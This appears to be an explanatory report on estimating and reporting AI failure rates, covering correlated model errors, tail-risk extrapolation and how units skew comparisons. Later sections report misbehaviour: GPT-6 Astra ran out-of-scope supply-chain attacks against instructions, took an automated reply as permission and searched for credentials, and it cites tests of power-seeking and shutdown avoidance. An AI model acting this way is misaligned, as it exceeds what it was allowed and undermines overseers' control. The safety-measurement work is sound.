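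Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all 67 models in one comparison failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The count is small, so the 95% interval is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Even so, a cause common to all the models would produce this kind of excess.

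Voting cannot correct errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on software by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models helped, but less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent.

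Different models' forecasting errors are also far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

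Copies of the same model have even more in common. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models observed a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and had to identify which convention each player was following. When a player had received a hint, three copies of one Claude model all misread that player 9.0% of the time. With different Claude models the figure was 7.5%, even though they were less accurate individually. The copies shared a default as well as knowledge, since most of them chose the first convention on the list when there was no hint.

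None of these errors was a catastrophe, so the figures can't be used to estimate β for catastrophic failures. But they do show that independence is a poor default assumption, especially for copies of one model. These copies differ only in their inputs and in the random choices they make when generating text, and how much those differences matter depends on how the failure probability varies from input to input.

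### The failure probability of a single query

A language model can give different responses to the same query. A query that gets a safe response in one test may therefore still have, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures in deployment from a much smaller test. They define three measures of risk:

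| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest failure probability among n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with a failure probability above a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once |

If the queries have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

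The three measures can differ greatly. If each of a million queries has a failure probability of 10^-6, the worst-query risk is 10^-6 and no query exceeds a threshold of 1%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extending the tail

The difficulty is that a test of 1,000 queries probably contains no example of a query that occurs once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test:

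1. Measure the failure probability p of each test query, and convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what fraction of all queries would score higher than each. For the highest score in a test of 1,000, this is about one in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these fractions.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries in deployment.

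The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest value approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of the fraction above a high score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give a reason to expect this for their scores, by analogy with how models improve during training, but the main support is that the line often fits.

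On the original scale, the logarithm of the failure probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75, so that the exponent goes from −8 to −6 to −4.5:

| Rarity of the query | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10^-8 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 10^-6 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 3 × 10^-5 | Forecast |
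| One in 100,000 | 4 × 10^-4 | Forecast |
| One in a million | 3 × 10^-3 | Forecast |

If the line continued indefinitely, the average failure probability over all queries would be about 3 × 10^-8, and the riskiest thousandth of queries would account for about 96% of it. A test of 1,000 queries would contain one of these on average, so its estimate of the average failure probability would usually be far too low, even if the tester measured each query's failure probability exactly.

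### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk for much larger sets. For comparison, they made a second forecast by fitting a log-normal curve to all the test queries, rather than a line to the ten riskiest. The errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

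| Forecast | Queries in deployment | Average error, line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | – | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was more accurate throughout, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so relying on a single forecast could badly mislead a developer.

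Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line tended to overestimate the risk.

They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. But a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it does as an agent.

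Most of the harmful-answer tests counted only one exact sentence, not the same information in other words, because calculating the probability of an exact sentence takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the deployment sets had no more than 10,000 queries.

The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but real attackers change their queries after seeing what works. The deployment sets were at most about a thousand times as large as the test sets. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody can check that forecast by running a billion test queries.

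### Newer models and a simple agent

Measuring a failure probability of 10^-4 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of responses to each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They altered the model so that it gave harmful responses more often, then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful response, that response counted as a thousandth of a failure.

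They also found that a model whose most likely response to a request is safe may still respond harmfully when sampled many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely response. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to another model, Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3.

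Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment because they divided 25 versions of each of 309 requests at random, so almost every request in the larger group also had versions in the smaller one.

Forecasts can be much less accurate on queries from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the line to prompts marked as toxic and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They explain that the line underestimates the worst case if the tail is heavier than the line implies, or if the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment.

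Researchers demonstrated the problem of missing inputs with a simple agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has a 94% chance of including at least one. Extrapolating from the agent's scores on ordinary layouts cannot predict what it will do in layouts with many traps.

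They solve this by training the agent itself so that its worst results lie closer to the line. In the grid, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and cut the worst loss of reward to less than a third. But they designed the grid to make the original forecast fail, and its agent is far simpler than one that works for hours with real tools. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that do not reason before answering. There is therefore little evidence so far that these forecasts work for long-running agents.

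### Different inputs and repeated inputs

Suppose an agent has an average failure probability of 10^-6 per input and receives a million independently drawn inputs. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, whether every input has a 10^-6 chance of causing a failure or one input in a million always causes one and the rest never do. In both cases, each draw leads to a failure with probability 10^-6.

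Repetition breaks the equivalence. Suppose the million inputs are really 1,000 different inputs, each repeated 1,000 times:

| How the risk is spread | A million different inputs | 1,000 inputs, 1,000 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Every input fails with probability 10^-6 | 63% | 63% |
| One input in 1,000 fails with probability 10^-3 | 63% | 47% |
| One input in a million always fails | 63% | 0.1% |

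The expected number of failures is one in every cell. In the bottom-right cell, there is only a 0.1% chance that the 1,000 inputs include a bad one, but if they do, the agent fails 1,000 times.

Copies that never communicate can also have common-cause failures this way. Suppose 1,000 copies each work through the same 1,000 inputs. Each copy then has a failure probability of about 10^-3, as in the first example of this section. If the risk is spread evenly across the inputs, the copies fail independently, and the chance that at least one fails is 63%. If the risk is concentrated in inputs on which the agent always fails, either every copy fails or none does. The agent's average failure rate is the same in both cases, so an operator who knows only that rate cannot tell how likely the copies are to fail together.

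Repeated inputs also weaken a test. A million clean trials on independent inputs would bound the failure rate at 3 × 10^-6. If the trials are 1,000 inputs run 1,000 times each, they show only that fewer than 0.3% of inputs always fail, a bound 1,000 times weaker. Driving the delivery robot along one route 1,000 times may reveal a failure that occurs at random, but it would reveal little about a dangerous crossing on another street.

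Concentrated risk is easier to remove once someone has found it, since an operator can block the input or keep robots away from the crossing. It is also easier to exploit, because an attacker who finds the one input in a million that always causes a failure can send it repeatedly, which raises the failure probability per query from 10^-6 to 1.

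## How the unit changes comparisons and reports

Suppose agent A fails in 2 of 10,000 ten-minute episodes, and agent B fails in 6 of 10,000 one-hour episodes. A ran for 1,667 hours in total and B for 10,000, so the ranking depends on the unit:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per episode | 2 × 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-4 | A |
| Failures per hour | 1.2 × 10^-3 | 6 × 10^-4 | B |

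An operator should compare the agents over whichever amount of use will be the same for both, such as the number of episodes or hours. If either agent inspects one building per episode and 1,000 buildings need inspecting, the operator should expect 0.2 failures from A and 0.6 from B. If the agent has to guard a warehouse for 1,000 hours, the expected number is 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The 1.2 assumes that A restarts every ten minutes, as in the test, or that its hazard is constant.

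An operator with a fixed backlog needs the failure rate per completed task, which is the rate per hour divided by tasks completed per hour. A's hourly rate is twice B's, so A is safer per task only if it completes tasks more than twice as fast. If A completes five tasks an hour and B completes two, their rates are 2.4 × 10^-4 and 3 × 10^-4 per task, and A is safer. If A completes only three, its rate rises to 4 × 10^-4 and B is safer.

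Eight failures are also too few to establish either ranking. If the agents had the same failure rate per hour, A would have at least two of the eight failures 32% of the time. If they had the same failure rate per episode, B would have at least six of the eight failures 14% of the time.

### How people read the same risk

The unit can also affect how dangerous a risk seems. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Across 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving, these rates give a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

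One experiment randomly assigned 79 people, mostly students, to see the risk of a car accident either per trip or over a lifetime of driving. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

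However, the single-trip group also read that seat belts were unnecessary, and the lifetime group read that they were important, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the argument. It also measured intentions, and Slovic and colleagues could not be sure that these would change whether people wore seat belts.

Their explanation is that people ignore dangers with a probability close to zero. In their earlier experiment, people played a farming game with several possible losses, each with an expected cost of about $495. In the game, 73% of players insured against a small loss that had a 25% probability, but only 33% insured against a ruinous loss that had a 0.2% probability.

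In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) had 46 undergraduates read an article that described the risks of mononucleosis, an infectious disease, as occurring either every day or every year. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated their own risk at 22.0 on average after the daily version and 4.9 after the yearly one. But the article gave no figures beyond "a significant number" of people. A significant number every day adds up to far more people than a significant number every year, so the students had good reason to find the daily version more worrying.

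With actual numbers, the effect went the other way. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death twice, about a week apart, once with daily figures and once with yearly ones, such as cancer killing 100 Australians every day or 36,500 every year. On a scale from 0 to 25, the average rating was 13.2 for the daily figures and 14.5 for the yearly ones. Ratings were higher with the yearly figures for all 11 causes, although 18 students gave higher ratings on average to the daily ones.

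Bonner and Newell attribute this to ratio bias, a tendency to focus on the size of a count and neglect what it is divided by. They cite an experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high.

*The impact of temporal framing of breast cancer risk* also failed to replicate the earlier finding that a nearer period makes a risk seem more serious. It compared the risk of breast cancer at ages 40 to 50 with the risk at 60 to 70. The risk is higher at the later ages, so the experiment changed the probability as well as the period.

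These results do not support a general rule that shorter or longer periods make a risk look worse. If ratio bias is the stronger effect when a report gives numbers, 3.65 catastrophes a year from the delivery fleet will seem worse than 0.01 a day, though the rates are equal.

### Distressed users, per week and per message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users of the chatbot show signs of serious distress, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares of users into people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users:

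| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot simply be added up.

A writer could describe the first row as one message in 10,000 or as more than half a million people a week. How the two figures relate depends on the number of messages per user. If the average user sent 28 messages a week (an invented figure), there would be 22.4 billion messages, of which 2.24 million would show signs of psychosis or mania, an average of four for each of the 560,000 people.

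This calculation does not work for the second row because its two shares are based on different events. The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Converting a weekly share of users to a yearly one also requires knowing how often the same people are counted again. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week and 7.8% if they were different people every week, assuming the user base stayed the same.

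These units are easy to confuse. heise online's *ChatGPT* gives the 0.15% as a share of conversations but calculates 1.2 million conversations a week from the number of users. If each user had five conversations a week, 0.15% of conversations would be 6 million.

The shares are uncertain because such messages are rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce a share of 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change significantly.

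These figures count demands on the model, so calculating a failure rate also requires the probability of a bad response. In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met the company's standards. But OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Multiplying 1.2 million people by the remaining 9% gives 108,000, which is therefore not a valid estimate of failures.

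OpenAI also estimates that its changes reduced substandard responses about self-harm and suicide by 65% in real use. Readers cannot convert that percentage into a number of responses without knowing the rate before the changes.

### Two tests that rank the same models differently

In September 2026, AISI published the results of a simulated security test of GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The filters that normally block such activity were switched off for the test.

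Most hours of ordinary use do not resemble this test, so dividing 29.2% by the length of a run would not give an hourly rate for ordinary use. The hourly rate also depends on how often a comparable situation arises and on the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. Suppose the probability of an attack in such a situation is also 29.2% in deployment and the safeguards miss one attack in ten. The rate is then 2.9 × 10^-5 per hour if a comparable situation arises once in 1,000 hours, and 2.9 × 10^-8 per hour if it arises once in a million hours.

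The probability of an attack may also differ in deployment. When AISI stated the permitted scope more clearly in the instructions, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. The model often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have refused permission. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

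A report that gives a percentage of runs also needs to give the number of runs. If the 29.2% came from 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 18% to 43%. With 480 runs, it would be 25% to 33%.

OpenAI's own test ranks the two models the other way round. The system card for Astra, in which OpenAI describes the model's safety tests, covers a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts: 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If Sol had the same number of tasks, the results compare as follows:

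| Test | What the rate counts | Astra | Sol | Astra's rate divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with a completed attack | 29.2% | 6.3% | 4.6 |
| OpenAI | Serious flags per task | 0.063% | 0.135% | 0.47 |

This reversal, unlike the one between agents A and B, would remain if both tests used the same unit, because the tests measured different behaviour under different conditions. Astra may be less likely than Sol to misbehave in routine coding and more likely to do so in AISI's scenario. Even within OpenAI's simulation, the ranking depends on which event is counted. Socket reports that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords, but fewer misalignment flags overall.

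OpenAI's count gives a rate of about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. Converting that to a rate per hour or per tool call would require the total duration of the tasks or the total number of calls.

AISI's later test of a hardened network shows why run length matters. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the simulated network in every completed run, so their success rates per run were equal. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was about a third as long, so it would break in roughly 2.8 times as often per hour (an exact figure would need the mean length). The article also gives the median token use, 73.1 million for GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists the test conditions, including that no security staff were there to respond.

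AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capabilities, so a failure rate per run applies only to runs with a similar limit on computing power.

### Disengagements and the flattering unit

Developers who publish a failure rate often choose its unit, and some units make their product look better. One example is the disengagement rate of self-driving cars. A disengagement occurs when a test car hands control back to its safety driver or the driver takes over.

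In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) include disengagements among the hazardous events a developer can count to argue that a car is safe. They measure these events per unit of distance because they consider a fixed test distance less ambiguous. Their model assumes that testing covers all intended driving conditions evenly, and they warn that favouring some conditions can lead to wrong conclusions.

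Suppose a car has ten disengagements per 1,000 miles in the city, where it averages 20 miles per hour, and one per 1,000 miles on motorways, where it averages 60. The developer tests it for 10,000 miles in the city and then adds 90,000 miles on motorways:

| Testing so far | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| City only | 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| City and motorways | 190 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

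The car has not improved, but its failure rate per mile has fallen by a factor of 5.3 and its failure rate per hour by a factor of 2.1. A developer who wanted to advertise rapid progress would report the rate per mile.

The developer can also lower the rate of disengagements per mile by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, but this may raise the risk of a crash. A low disengagement rate is therefore weak evidence of safety without a record of crashes and the instructions given to drivers.

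Critics, too, can choose units to suit their case. A writer can cite 1.2 million people a week to alarm the public about ChatGPT, or 0.05% of messages to reassure it.

A developer accused of choosing a flattering unit can reply, with some truth, that every unit is useful to someone. Passengers choosing how to make a journey want the risk for that distance, while an operator paying for hours of service wants the risk per hour. Slovic and colleagues similarly observe that, when considering seat belts, motorists think about one trip and safety officials about millions, and each side believes "with some justice" that it is right.

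A useful unit can still mislead if the developer chose it after seeing the results. Choosing the unit before the test prevents this. Publishing the failure counts and the exposure also helps, because readers can then calculate the rate that suits their purpose.

### What a convertible report contains

Suppose an operator wants to run five copies of agent A for 100 hours each. The operator can't work out how likely a failure is from "2 failures in 10,000 episodes" without knowing how long an episode lasts. Each episode lasts ten minutes, so the failure rate is 1.2 × 10^-3 per hour, and the expected number of failures in the 500 total hours is 0.6.

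If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 45%. If they always fail together, it is 11%, because only the 100 elapsed hours count. Both figures assume that the operator's conditions match those of the test, including the restart every ten minutes.

A report that allows this calculation therefore needs the seven items below. The last column fills them in for a trial of 20 delivery robots over one year:

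| Item | What it is for | Delivery robot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Event and number of events | Defines the numerator | Collisions that kill or seriously injure someone: none |
| Total exposure | Gives the rate, or an upper bound if there were no failures | 36,500 operating hours, 182,500 miles, 73,000 trips |
| Operating conditions | Show where the rate applies | City pavements, 5 miles per hour, about one person an hour stepping in front of each robot |
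| Run lengths | Convert episodes to hours and show how long a run the test covered | 30 minutes for every trip |
| Decisions per hour | Convert hours to decisions | 36,000 |
| Number of copies | Separates many short deployments from a few long ones | 20 robots, each driving five hours a day |
| Known dependence | Helps in estimating the chance that several copies fail together | Same software, same city, updates to all robots on the same day |

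If one run can contain several failures, the report should give both the number of failures and the number of runs with at least one, as AISI did for its test in July.

For a language-model agent, the operating conditions include the tools it can use, the active safeguards, any limit on computing power and how the testers chose the tasks. The number of tool calls can replace decisions per hour if the report defines what counts as one call.

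When runs vary in length, a developer could publish each run's duration, number of actions, conditions and outcome. If those details are confidential, the developer could publish totals for several ranges of run length, which would still let readers calculate failure rates per run and per hour and see whether they change with length.
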